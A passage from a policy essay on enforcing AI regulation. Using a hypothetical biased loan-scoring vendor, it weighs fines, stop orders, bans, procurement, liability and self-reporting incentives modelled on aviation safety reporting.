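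The maximum fine is also low for small companies, because the Act's fines for high-risk systems use whichever limit is *lower* for small and medium-sized firms. If the loan vendor's turnover is €3 million, it can be fined at most €90,000. With a 1% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €900.

### Orders, bans, contracts and lawsuits

Other sanctions can work where fines don't, and the quickest is an order to stop or correct something. In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after publishing more information about how it used personal data and adding ways to object. Getting a comparable change through a fine would have taken years. The supervisor could similarly order the bank to stop using version 3.2 of the loan model for freelancers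 until the gap falls below five points. This would protect freelancers who apply before a fine is paid in 2029.

A full market ban is more powerful but harder to use. If the supervisor banned the vendor's model overnight, several banks would be unable to score applicants, who would be the first to suffer. A regulator that relies on bans may never impose one, and companies will notice. Regulators should reserve bans for providers that refuse access or deceive inspectors, because nobody can judge whether those providers' systems are safe.

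Public buyers have an advantage over regulators because they don't have to prove a breach. A state bank could refuse to buy any scoring model without a recent audit, and the vendor would have to get one or lose the sale. Latham & Watkins mention another cheap tool, publishing enforcement actions, which gives private buyers the same information. But procurement rules affect only vendors that sell to the state, and a department that badly wants a product may overlook a missing audit.

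Liability lets victims claim compensation, so those responsible for a fault pay more when it does more damage. It works poorly for opaque decisions, because victims must first find out what happened. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped them do so, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly refused loan. The designer would need another legal basis, such as the GDPR, and would have to show what loss the refusal caused her.

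Transparency duties are probably best enforced by an order with a deadline and a daily penalty for missing it, backed by large fines for concealment. The order makes a company produce the missing document, and the fines punish companies that concealed it in the hope that no one would ask. The White House Accord includes no such orders, penalties or fines.

### Do penalties discourage disclosure?

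Companies object that if regulators punish them for the problems they report, they will stop looking for problems or stop writing them down. This objection is stronger than most, because hiding a problem can cost a company less than reporting it. Suppose reporting an incident always leads to a €2 million fine, while hiding it carries a 1% chance of a €60 million fine. Hiding costs €0.6 million on average, so an honest company pays more than three times as much as a dishonest one.

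Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. They also note that if a duty to report depends on what a risk assessment finds, a company can avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment, unless a rule sets how thorough it must be.

The EU's code partly reassures companies, since its signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis believes this helps to explain why OpenAI filed a report it may not have been required to file. But this wording doesn't rule out the Commission fining a company for what its report reveals.

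American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for crimes or accidents. Regulators learn of thousands of errors they would otherwise have missed, and use the reports to fix confusing procedures before they cause a crash.

An AI regulator could copy this by punishing failure to report an incident more heavily than the incident itself. If the loan vendor reported the gap within three days and corrected it on schedule, it would pay no fine. If the supervisor found the gap first, the vendor would pay the full fine, plus a further penalty if its records showed that it already knew. The exemption shouldn't cover a fault the vendor has reported before and failed to fix, or stop applicants from claiming compensation. The exemption also works only if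 hiding a gap is risky. If the chance of being caught is 1%, a sales director who expects clients to cancel when they read the report may prefer to hide the gap, even though reporting it would carry no fine.
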